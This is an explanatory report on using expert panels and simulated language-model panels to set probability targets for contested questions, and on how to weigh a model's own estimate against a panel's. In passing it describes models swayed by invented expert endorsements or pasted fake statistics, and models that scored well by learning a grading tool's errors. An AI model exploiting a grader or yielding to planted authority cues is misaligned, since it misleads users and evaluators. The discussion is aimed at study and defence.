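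Targets can go out of date because a panel's answer reflects the evidence on the day it met. If a large trial then finds no harm, a model trained to give a probability of 0.48 may keep giving it. To test for this, the developer can take held-out questions on which important evidence appeared after the panel met, and compare the model's probabilities with and without that evidence in the prompt. Igoe and colleagues describe a suitable measure. When new evidence leads a calibrated model to double its odds on a set of claims, those claims should turn out true at double the earlier odds. If they turn out true at four times the earlier odds, the model is updating too little. Storing the date with every target also helps the developer see which ones need a new panel.

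Training a model toward a target probability may change the probability it states without changing what it otherwise relies on. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model trained to forecast events, using probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The probes' estimates of whether a forecast was right were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, though the comparison somewhat favours the probes because they learned from known outcomes. Removing an influential news article often changed the forecast, but in 23% of such cases the written reasoning stayed the same. A developer can test for a mismatch without access to the model's internals by asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. If a model gives a probability of 0.48 for a $100,000 loss but advises paying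 $80,000 to avert it, the advice implies a probability above 0.8. Once the question resolves, the developer can score both figures to see which was closer.

**Limited transfer to new topics.** Igoe and colleagues trained the numerical version of their model on two of the three fields and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the full model's performance on drug effects but only 26% on genetic variants. The calibration carried over, which was easier because the fields shared a base rate of one half, but the ability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones did not. A developer should hold out whole subjects, because a random split would hide this problem, as it can when seed questions are related. The developer should also choose some subjects with different base rates and report calibration and ranking separately.

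Like good scores on seed questions, passing all five checks is only indirect evidence about questions that never resolve.

### What a panel dataset would cost

No published work seems to have trained a language model on probabilities formally elicited from an expert panel. Existing experiments use annotators' votes, market prices, other models' confidence or known outcomes as training targets.

Cost is an obvious reason. Turtel and colleagues used software to build their 8,041 questions from news reports, and the OpenForesight dataset that Sarfati and colleagues used has about 52,000 training questions. If each of ten experts spent half an hour on each question, including the evidence summary, two private answers and a short discussion, a set as large as Turtel and colleagues' 7,076 training questions would take 35,380 expert hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. At $150 an hour, that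 is $5.3 million before paying anyone to write the questions or run the meetings. A set of 200 questions would take 1,000 hours and cost $150,000.

The smaller set is affordable for a large AI company but probably too small to teach a model calibration from scratch. A better plan is to train the model on thousands of questions that resolve, then use the panels mainly for testing. If the model is still consistently off on contested questions, the developer could fine-tune it on 150 of the 200 targets and hold out the other 50, from different subjects, to test whether the correction generalises. Adding seed questions to each panel's list would cost little more, and once their answers are known, the developer could check whether training toward the experts' judgments also made the model more accurate.

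## Language models as members of the panel

Human panels are too slow and expensive to supply targets for thousands of questions. A Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 22 specialists discussed whether language models could replace the experts on these panels. Some worried that the idea was new and unvalidated, but many wanted to test it, partly because few people understand both AI and the fields it might endanger.

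### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave language models every role in a Delphi study. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The organisers describe the quantity and summarise the evidence, as they would for people.
2. They give this material to a model five times, each time telling it to answer as a different expert. For cyberattacks, these personas included a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
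3. Each persona gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons without seeing the others' answers.
4. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values, without recommending a number or attributing views to particular personas.
5. Each persona reads the summary and answers again. The analyst then takes the mean or median, or a linear pool if the personas gave percentiles.

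GPT-5.1 took $11 and about 11 minutes to redo a study in which nine human experts had estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability.

### Tests that stand in for the truth

Such panels estimate quantities whose true values are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested them on similar quantities with known values. They used three benchmarks that record how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's success rate and asked five personas to estimate it from the other agents' results and a short description of each agent. The average estimates from the formerly leading models GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. These estimates were typically off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the other agents' average would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

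In a second test, the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, and the estimates on two of the three benchmarks were negatively correlated with the truth. With the names restored, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92. The panels were therefore using what they knew about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

These correlations are weaker evidence about contested questions than they seem. On the benchmark BountyBench, agents are usually much better at fixing security flaws than at detecting them, so predicting the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. The panels reached about 0.96 overall but only 0.71 within a type of task. They also had a table of similar agents' scores, so they could place the missing agent between a stronger and a weaker one, but a panel on whether carboxymethylcellulose inflames the gut would have no such table.

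The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals. A reference distribution built from them would probably be too narrow, even if its centre were accurate.

### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also reran three human studies. In the first, by Murray and colleagues, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5 percentage points on average, and Opus's by 12.8. The two panels differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to the first panel than the second panel was, but it must have differed from the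 second panel by at least 11.6 points, and nobody knows which panel was more accurate.

In the second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues asked how AI would change ransomware attacks. The simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not always on counts. For the number of attackers with access to the most capable AI, the human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus's was 175. Barrett and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their own simulated experts, whose probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average but whose estimates of other quantities were sometimes up to 70% lower.

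The third was the ice-sheet elicitation by Bamber and colleagues. For 2050 with high warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The human results were published in 2019, so the models' training data may have included them, yet the models' figures for 2050 were still much lower. Close agreement on cyberattacks therefore does not guarantee agreement in other fields.

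### Why the spread is misleading

The personas are supposed to provide the variety that a human panel gets from people with different backgrounds. In the ransomware study, they provided less of it than a change of model did:

| Average difference, in percentage points | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| The same persona on different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

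In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" also made little difference, changing GPT-5.1's estimates by 3.0 points and Opus's by 1.9. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that changing the persona also affected text labels less than changing the model did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, different personas on one model agreed at 0.68 to 0.90, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 for different models with the same persona.

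Information about real individuals seems to help more than invented backgrounds. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, the simulated CFOs' answers had about three-quarters of the real survey's standard deviation. For people answering the survey for the first time, the figure was only about a quarter, and it rose when the model had more historical data.

Mediation then removes most of the remaining variety, without necessarily making the answers more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 small models 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates. When five copies of a model discussed their answers over three rounds, the spread fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed. Simply averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the copies'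 errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low.

The spread of a simulated panel is therefore a poor measure of expert disagreement. In the ten-expert example, the two camps are 0.4 apart because they believe in different mechanisms. Five personas on one model might be within 0.01 of each other on the same claim. An evaluator who used their spread as a target would teach a model to report a consensus that doesn't exist. The standard error would also mislead, because answers half a percentage point apart make the average look very precise, although switching to another company's model would move it by several points.

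Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at first-round answers and at differences between models instead. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports looking at differences between models, since the 13 models disagreed more about texts that also divided human annotators. These differences can thus help identify disputed questions, but they don't measure how far apart the experts are.

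Models from different companies also share many errors. Spiro (2026) compared three older models' forecasts on 568 questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of that correlation comes from the outcomes themselves. For example, two forecasters who always answer 0.5 have perfectly correlated errors because each outcome moves both errors in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič's numerical questions avoid this problem. Different models' average errors on them still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers adjusted for a general tendency to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. Using better models may not help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

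### Cooke's weights for language models

If some models judge uncertainty better than others, an analyst could give them more weight. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's approach to groups of models answering multiple-choice exam questions. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seed questions and tested the weighted pools on the rest. For each subject, they calculated s, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct seed answers, and set

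weight of model i = exp(sᵢ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

Under this weighting, a model that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.8 gets twice the weight of one that gives each 0.4. The Classical Model instead multiplies statistical accuracy by information and can give an expert zero weight.

They compared these weights with a majority vote, an equal-weight average, weights based on the share of correct seed answers in each subject, and "global" weights that use one log score for all subjects. The table gives the results for seven models of mixed quality on MMLU-Pro, the harder of two exams. A confident error is a wrong answer given a probability above 0.7. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all options, so it isn't comparable with the earlier Brier scores.

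| Method | Right answers | Brier score | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 88.0% | 0.231 | 3.3% |
| Cooke-style weights | 87.8% | 0.231 | 1.8% |
| Global weights | 87.0% | 0.246 | 1.8% |
| Accuracy weights | 85.3% | 0.264 | 1.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.2% | 0.259 | 5.0% |
| Equal weights | 83.8% | 0.277 | 1.8% |

The Cooke-style weights clearly beat equal weights, mainly by limiting how much weaker models hurt the result. They did no better than the best single model on accuracy or the Brier score, but they nearly halved the number of confident errors. With three strong models on the easier exam, the accuracy of all the methods fell within half a percentage point, and majority vote was highest.

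The weights were most useful when a model failed in only one subject. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial members to a panel of three real models and made them confidently wrong about economics but generally reliable elsewhere. The panel got 67% of the economics questions right with equal weighting, 85% with global weights and 89% with Cooke-style weights.

Separate weights for each subject need enough seed questions. With five per subject, the Cooke-style weights gave 85.9% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, slightly below the global weights. With fifty, they gave 87.4%, above the global weights. A contested question might have only ten or fifteen good seed questions, so a single weight per model may be safer.

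An evaluator who needs a calibration target should also check the pool's confidence. With three strong models on MMLU-Pro, the Cooke-style pool had an expected calibration error of 0.114, versus 0.051 for the majority vote. The pool was probably underconfident, because averaging the probabilities of already cautious members makes the result even more cautious.

Models' training data may also contain the answers to seed questions. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 254 prediction-market questions. Large commercial models seemed 35.8% better than small ones on the main set, but only 8.9% better on questions settled after every model's training data ended. Weights based on older questions would therefore partly reward memorization. On the newer questions, weights learned from data still beat simple averages, but the models remained much less accurate than the market.

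### Asking one model for several estimates

A method that needs fewer model calls is to ask one model for several estimates in a single reply and average them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked for five estimates with weights adding up to 1. For one unlikely statement, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. It had given 2% when asked for a single number.

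Jhang planned 45 tests in advance, using tasks that often produce biased judgements. Some measured biases in single answers and others compared the two formats. Eleven showed an effect that held up after allowing for missing answers, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. A model that has learned that an event happened should give it a probability of 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b about 10 points further from 100%, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer.

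In a follow-up experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. The error differed by only about 0.05 points between the weighted and unweighted averages, so the request itself had made the estimates worse. Five numbers in one reply are not independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. An evaluator shouldn't treat them as five opinions or assume that their average is less biased than a single answer.

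### Circular targets

Suppose a developer uses a simulated panel to set the target for a contested question. Let q be the credence that the evidence supports and b the error that the panel's models share. If the panel has enough members for their individual errors to cancel out, the target is

t = q + b

A model trained to match t has a squared distance of zero from t but b² from q. Adding more models to the panel doesn't reduce b, and testing the trained model against the same panel can't reveal b.

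If a developer used the simulated ice-sheet panels for 2050, the target would be about 65 millimetres. The trained model would get a perfect score for answering 65 millimetres, while a model that gave the human experts' figure of 120 would be scored as badly wrong. The agreement between two companies' models may only reflect training on the same texts, so it would not necessarily confirm the target. If later panels included models trained on this target, the panel members would agree even more closely without any new evidence about ice.

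According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), researchers used Perspective API, an automated tool that scores how toxic a text is, both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. Models that had learned the tool's mistakes scored well because the tool made the same mistakes when grading them.

High agreement between models can't rule out a bias they all share. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models from eight laboratories place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales of political position. The models agreed closely, at 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But Gara points out that no statistic calculated from the models' ratings alone can detect a shared bias. Detecting one requires comparing the ratings with outcomes, new measurements or the judgments of human experts.

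Human experts are a useful check only if they haven't copied a model's answer. Spiro looked for signs of copying in 179 forecasting questions that were open when ChatGPT launched. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the true outcomes. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced them. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it measured. Panel organisers should ask experts to give their first private answers without consulting a language model, and to say later whether they used one.

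### What simulated panels are good for

A simulated panel can help organisers draft questions even if its estimates are wrong. Before inviting any experts, organisers can give a draft to several models and prompt each to restate the quantity, list its assumptions and give its starting number. People then decide which reading the question should have.

This would have caught an ambiguity in the ransomware study. Its worksheet listed a 30% payment rate for successful attacks and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who paid, but the question about the average ransom didn't specify whether to include victims who paid nothing. Four of the five personas on each model started from 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, while the human experts had started from $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to cover only victims who pay, every persona's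 estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

The organisers should look for such problems before mediation. Under the original wording, one Opus persona had read the question as the humans did and answered $575,000. After the mediator described this answer as notably higher than the others, the persona lowered it to $275,000. The written reasons didn't reveal Opus's misunderstanding, and Lorenz and Fritz found it only by reading the model's longer reasoning.

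Simulated panels can also suggest arguments that a human panel should consider. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) recommends them for exploration and generating hypotheses, but not for replacing experts. In its security survey, models' answers rarely resembled those of the human experts they were imitating.

Finally, a simulated panel can provisionally update a human panel's result. Suppose the experts' pooled probability that the additive causes harm is 0.48, and a new trial finds no inflammation. A simulated panel gives 0.30 without the trial and 0.20 with it, so its odds fall from 0.43 to 0.25, a factor of 0.58. Applying that factor to the experts' odds of 0.92 gives 0.54, or a probability of 0.35. This method cancels out the models' shared error if that error multiplies their odds by the same amount before and after the trial, but it doesn't correct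 an error in how much the trial shifts their odds.

Lorenz and Fritz's update illustrates the second kind of error. They added observations made after 2018 to the ice-sheet evidence, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 with high warming, the median dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Yet in the new data, the three ice sheets had together added only about 0.4 millimetres more to sea level than the earlier trend, a difference within the margin of error. The observations may also have been in GPT-5.1's training data already, since their main source dates from 2023. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change is right. An evaluator should repeat the panel several times with and without the new evidence to see how much of the change is chance. The evaluator should also use evidence newer than the model's training data and label the result as provisional until the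 experts can review it.

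## When a model should depart from the expert target

A model that has learned to match a panel will repeat the panel's answer even after a new trial has made it doubtful. Developers therefore have to decide when the model should give a different figure. Suppose a panel gives a pooled probability of 0.30 to the claim that 5 grams of carboxymethylcellulose a day causes more than 5 extra cases of gut inflammation per 1,000 people. A model that hasn't seen the panel's answer gives 0.60. The argument that it should state 0.30 anyway has three premises:

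1. Experts hold most of the relevant evidence.
2. Their pooled judgement is better calibrated than the model's.
3. The target reports that judgement fairly.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't justify complete deference, because a less accurate judge can still improve a better one's estimate if the two make different mistakes. Stating exactly 0.30 is best only if the model's estimate adds nothing to the panel's. The premises should instead help determine how much weight to give the model's 0.60.

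### Who holds the evidence

Experts have a clear advantage over a model in unpublished knowledge. Someone who runs dietary trials knows which volunteers abandon their diets and which failed experiments were never published. Experts have a smaller advantage on published work, since a model's training data can include far more papers than anyone could read, including some from neighbouring fields. Their advantage also shrinks as the panel's answer ages.

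A developer can measure how much of a disagreement comes from evidence the panel lacked. Suppose the panel's answer is 0.30, and the model gives 0.55 when it sees only the panel's evidence summary and 0.60 when it also sees a trial published after the panel met. Applying the same change in odds to the panel's answer, as in the provisional updates from simulated panels, raises it to 0.34. The rest of the gap, from 0.34 to 0.60, comes from the model and the panel reading the same evidence differently. How much weight the model's reading deserves depends on how well the model judges evidence.

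### How AI forecasters compare with people

Nobody can compare calibration on the contested questions themselves, so the comparison has to use questions that resolve. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best AI bots. In its spring 2026 round, Metaculus compared the teams on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores since 2024, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

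| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means if the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.60, the bots gave it about 0.49. A score of −0.26 means the two probabilities were almost identical.

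The summer result is a statistical tie, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so one team could still be slightly better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Pooling more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) changed his mind within a year about whether AI systems were close to the best human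 forecasters, though he works with a company that builds such systems.

These results make it hard to assume that people are better calibrated than AI on short-term events. The people in these tests were professional forecasters, not specialists. But a panel of specialists might not have done much better, since superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were about as accurate as experts were on the experts' own subjects.

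### From news events to disputed science

Skill at forecasting events may not carry over to a dispute about gut mucus. Forecasting questions usually resolve soon. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), which tested older models, used questions that resolved in 38 days on average. Over such a period, a forecaster can do well by knowing how often similar events happen, reading the latest news and assuming that little will change, but these methods don't show whether an additive thins mucus.

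Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from a company that sells human forecasts, objects that forecasters can use sports databases or climate records to answer some of the ForecastBench questions that supposedly test judgement about new events. Other questions come with a prediction-market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it, so a program that copied the price would have done better than most of them. On a contested question, the nearest equivalent to a market price is the panel's own answer, and a model that copies it contributes nothing new.

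Tests closer to science are less encouraging. On the drug and gene hypotheses described earlier, strong general models had no better Brier scores than always answering 0.5 would give, though training on similar results helped a smaller model. Experts' performance on seed questions may likewise not carry over to the disputed question. A fair comparison would test both the model and the panel on questions as close to the dispute as possible, such as what forthcoming trials of other thickeners will find.

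### Who picks the panel

A target can accurately reflect a panel's answers and still misrepresent the field, because those answers depend partly on who was chosen for the panel. Suppose 100 specialists are qualified to judge the additive. Sixty give the claim a probability of 0.2 and forty give it 0.6, so the field's mean is 0.36. An organiser who chooses which ten to invite could get a pooled probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. An organiser who draws ten at random will usually get one between about 0.24 and 0.48.

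No obvious organiser is neutral. An AI company may prefer a figure that attracts few complaints, a regulator may have already approved the additive, and the leaders of a professional society may all belong to one school of thought. Drawing names at random from a published list removes most of the organiser's discretion, though someone still has to decide who is on the list. On important questions, a second body could convene its own panel. In this example, two random panels of ten would differ by more than 0.17 only about one time in twenty, so a larger gap would suggest that the organisers had drawn from different pools or asked different questions.

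Other unfair targets are easier to spot. The model should not repeat a figure that answers a differently worded question or that a decisive trial has made out of date, and it should not treat the share of experts who accept a claim as the probability that the claim is true. Developers don't need to compare the model's judgement with the panel's in these cases, because the target isn't the panel's judgement of the user's question.

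### Experts, novices and equals

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers a novice choosing between experts who disagree. The novice can look at how the experts argue, how many others agree with them, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because some specialist claims eventually become easy for anyone to check. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can see whether the eclipse happens. Answers to contested questions can't yet be checked this way, so the only track records come from related questions.

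A capable model can assess some of the experts' arguments, so it is not quite a novice. Adam Elga and David Christensen have defended the equal-weight view, which holds that when people who are equally likely to be right disagree, they should give both opinions the same weight. Here that would produce 0.45. Critics such as Thomas Kelly reply that the original evidence still matters, so someone who reasoned well from it shouldn't have to move halfway toward someone who reasoned badly.

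Kelly may be right about what is rational, but his reply gives developers little they can apply, because a model that has reasoned badly can be just as confident as one that has reasoned well. Christensen's version of the opposing view has a more useful rule, that a reason for trusting the other side less must not depend on the reasoning in dispute. Under this rule, the model can't trust the panel less for saying 0.30 because it thinks the right answer is 0.60. The weight it gives its own answer must be based on something else, such as its results on other questions. The exception is an error that anyone can check. If the panel's evidence summary gave a trial's dose as 15 grams when it was 5, the model should correct the mistake and say so.

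### Models swayed by a title

Training a model to respect expert panels could also make it too ready to trust anyone who sounds like an expert. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. When they described that assistant as a specialist, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers, compared with 10.0% when the assistant was anonymous. Disagreement from a specialist lowered all five models' accuracy by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

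If a model is usually right, changing its answers raises accuracy only if it changes wrong answers at a much higher rate than right ones. If a share a of its first answers is right, the rate for wrong answers divided by the rate for right ones must exceed a / (1 − a). For example, a model that gets 90 of 100 answers right and then reverses 5% of those 90 loses 4.5 right answers on average. It would have to reverse 45% of the ten wrong answers to make up for that loss.

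This experiment shows that a specialist label can change a model's answer even when the evidence in the prompt already settles the question. It doesn't show that deferring to a panel is a mistake, because its specialist always contradicted the model and was therefore right only when the model was wrong. Against a 90% accurate model, such a specialist would be right 10% of the time, and real experts would do much better. Newer models seem less susceptible. When both sources gave the same argument, the label added 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points to the reversal rate of three older models, but only about 2 points across four newer ones.

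An endorser's seniority can also sway a model. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 small and mid-sized open models by adding a line saying who favoured a particular answer. Without the added line, a small DeepSeek model got 54.3% of one set of medical exam questions right. Its accuracy fell to 52.4% when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and to 18.7% when a board-certified physician did. The model also became more confident. It is reasonable to give a physician more weight than a student, but a single line with no argument changed the model's answer on about 60% of the questions.

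Precise numbers can have a similar effect. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, asked six models to combine conflicting estimates from four sources. In one scenario, an analyst reported a customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400 with a 95% interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, when the correct width would be roughly 4 points. The models nearly always identified this flaw when they reviewed the claim alone. But when they combined the sources, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method had about 74% of the effect of adding valid ones across the three scenarios. Instructions to check the statistics made several models rely less on valid figures as well as impossible ones.

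A user could shift the model's answer by pasting in an invented expert panel result with a convincing method section. Developers should keep real panel results in a database the model can consult, and train it to treat pasted results as unverified. They should also ask the model for its own estimate before showing it the panel's figure, because an estimate made afterward would not be independent.

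### What developers ask of their models

AI companies' published rules limit how far a model may simply adopt a panel's number. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. They ask for balanced information on disputed matters, but not false balance where the evidence is clear. They also reject hedging everything, so a model can't satisfy them by calling every contested question uncertain.

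OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version in October 2026 organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is supporting people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. The February 2025 version told models to assume an objective point of view by default and to express uncertainty, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

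Matching a panel can conflict with these rules. If a model estimates 0.60 from all the evidence but tells a user that the probability is 0.30, it misstates its own uncertainty. Anthropic's rule about official bodies would apply even if a government had convened the panel. But ignoring the panel would break the same rule, because the judgement of ten informed people is evidence. The conflict mostly disappears if the model says whose number it is giving. For example, it can say "The panel's pooled probability was 30%", which is true whatever the model's own estimate is.

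Giving two camps equal space suggests that they are equally likely to be right, even when the pooled probability for one of them is 0.05. A model can describe both positions fairly and still give the probability for each.

### Weighting the panel and the model

If the panel and the model have both answered questions that later resolved, an evaluator can calculate how much weight each deserves. Write B for a Brier score and D for the average squared difference between the panel's probabilities and the model's. If the model gets a weight of w and the panel gets 1 − w, the Brier score of their weighted average is

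(1 − w) × B(panel) + w × B(model) − w(1 − w) × D

The last term is the benefit of combining estimates that differ. The score is lowest when

w = 1/2 − (B(model) − B(panel)) / (2D)

The procedure then has four steps:

1. Pick questions close to the contested claim that will resolve after the model's training data ends, and have the panel and the model answer them separately.
2. Once the answers are known, calculate both Brier scores and D. Suppose the panel scores 0.16, the model scores 0.18 and D is 0.05.
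3. Calculate the model's weight, using 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. Here it is 0.5 − 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for the panel.
4. Average the two answers to the contested question. The result is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.39.

The formula already discounts evidence that the panel and the model shared on the resolved questions, because judges who rely on the same evidence tend to give similar probabilities. If the Brier scores were unchanged but D were 0.025, the model's weight would fall to 0.1 and the combined probability to 0.33. At a D of 0.02, the weight would be zero and the model should give the panel's answer.

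If the model and the panel share more evidence on the contested question than on the others, for instance because both rely on the same three trials, the evaluator should reduce the model's weight further. If the model's training data included the panel's report, the evaluator should give the model's answer no weight, because it is not independent of the panel's.

The data will rarely determine the weight precisely. With the scores in this example, 20 resolved questions would give w a standard error of about 0.4, so the best weight could be almost anything from 0 to 1. Even 400 questions would leave a standard error of about 0.09. A typical panel answers 10 to 20 seed questions, so the evaluator should choose a modest starting weight for the model in advance and let the results change it only slightly. The evaluator should also show how the answer depends on the weight. For example, if a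 precaution is worthwhile above a probability of 0.35, it is not worthwhile at the panel's 0.30 but is at the combined 0.39, and the decision changes when the model's weight passes one sixth.

Users should see the experts' estimate, the model's own estimate and the combination of the two. A model might reply that a panel of ten specialists gave the claim a 30% chance in March, that its own estimate is 60%, and that weighting the two by past performance gives 39%. It should also explain the difference, such as a later trial or greater reliance on animal studies. Forecasters already publish results this way. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows probabilities from experts, a forecasting community and AI systems, along with the AI systems' reasons.

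### If every system gives the same number

A shared target can do harm even if it is as accurate as any alternative, because everyone who relies on it makes the same mistakes. Suppose 100 hospitals each follow advice that has a 20% chance of being wrong. On average, 20 hospitals will be wrong whether they use one source or 100 independent ones. But with one source there is a 20% chance that all 100 are wrong at once, while with independent sources the chance that more than half are wrong is less than one in a billion.

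People who compare several chatbots may also mistake repeated answers for independent confirmation. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would have agreed with the first regardless of the truth. If three AI systems all repeat one panel's 30% estimate, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the panel's own estimate.

When AI systems repeat an official number, they can delay its correction. Suppose new trials would lead a new panel to a pooled probability of 0.60, but every AI system its members use gives 0.30, and they move halfway towards that figure. The panel will then arrive at 0.45, and its members will seem to agree more than they do, as happens with group pressure inside a panel. Collecting answers privately before discussion helps only if the members haven't already been influenced by the official number.

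Research could suffer too. A 10% chance that a mechanism is real may justify funding one laboratory to study it, but if every funder's AI system presents 10% as a reason to fund something else, nobody will do the work. Interest groups would also have a strong incentive to lobby over an official figure that reaches a billion users, so the choice of panel matters even more.

Developers can use the same panel results and still show their models' own estimates separately. They can also put a date on each target and fund second panels on the questions that affect the most people. Making AI systems disagree on purpose would be a poor remedy, because it would give some users worse answers than necessary.
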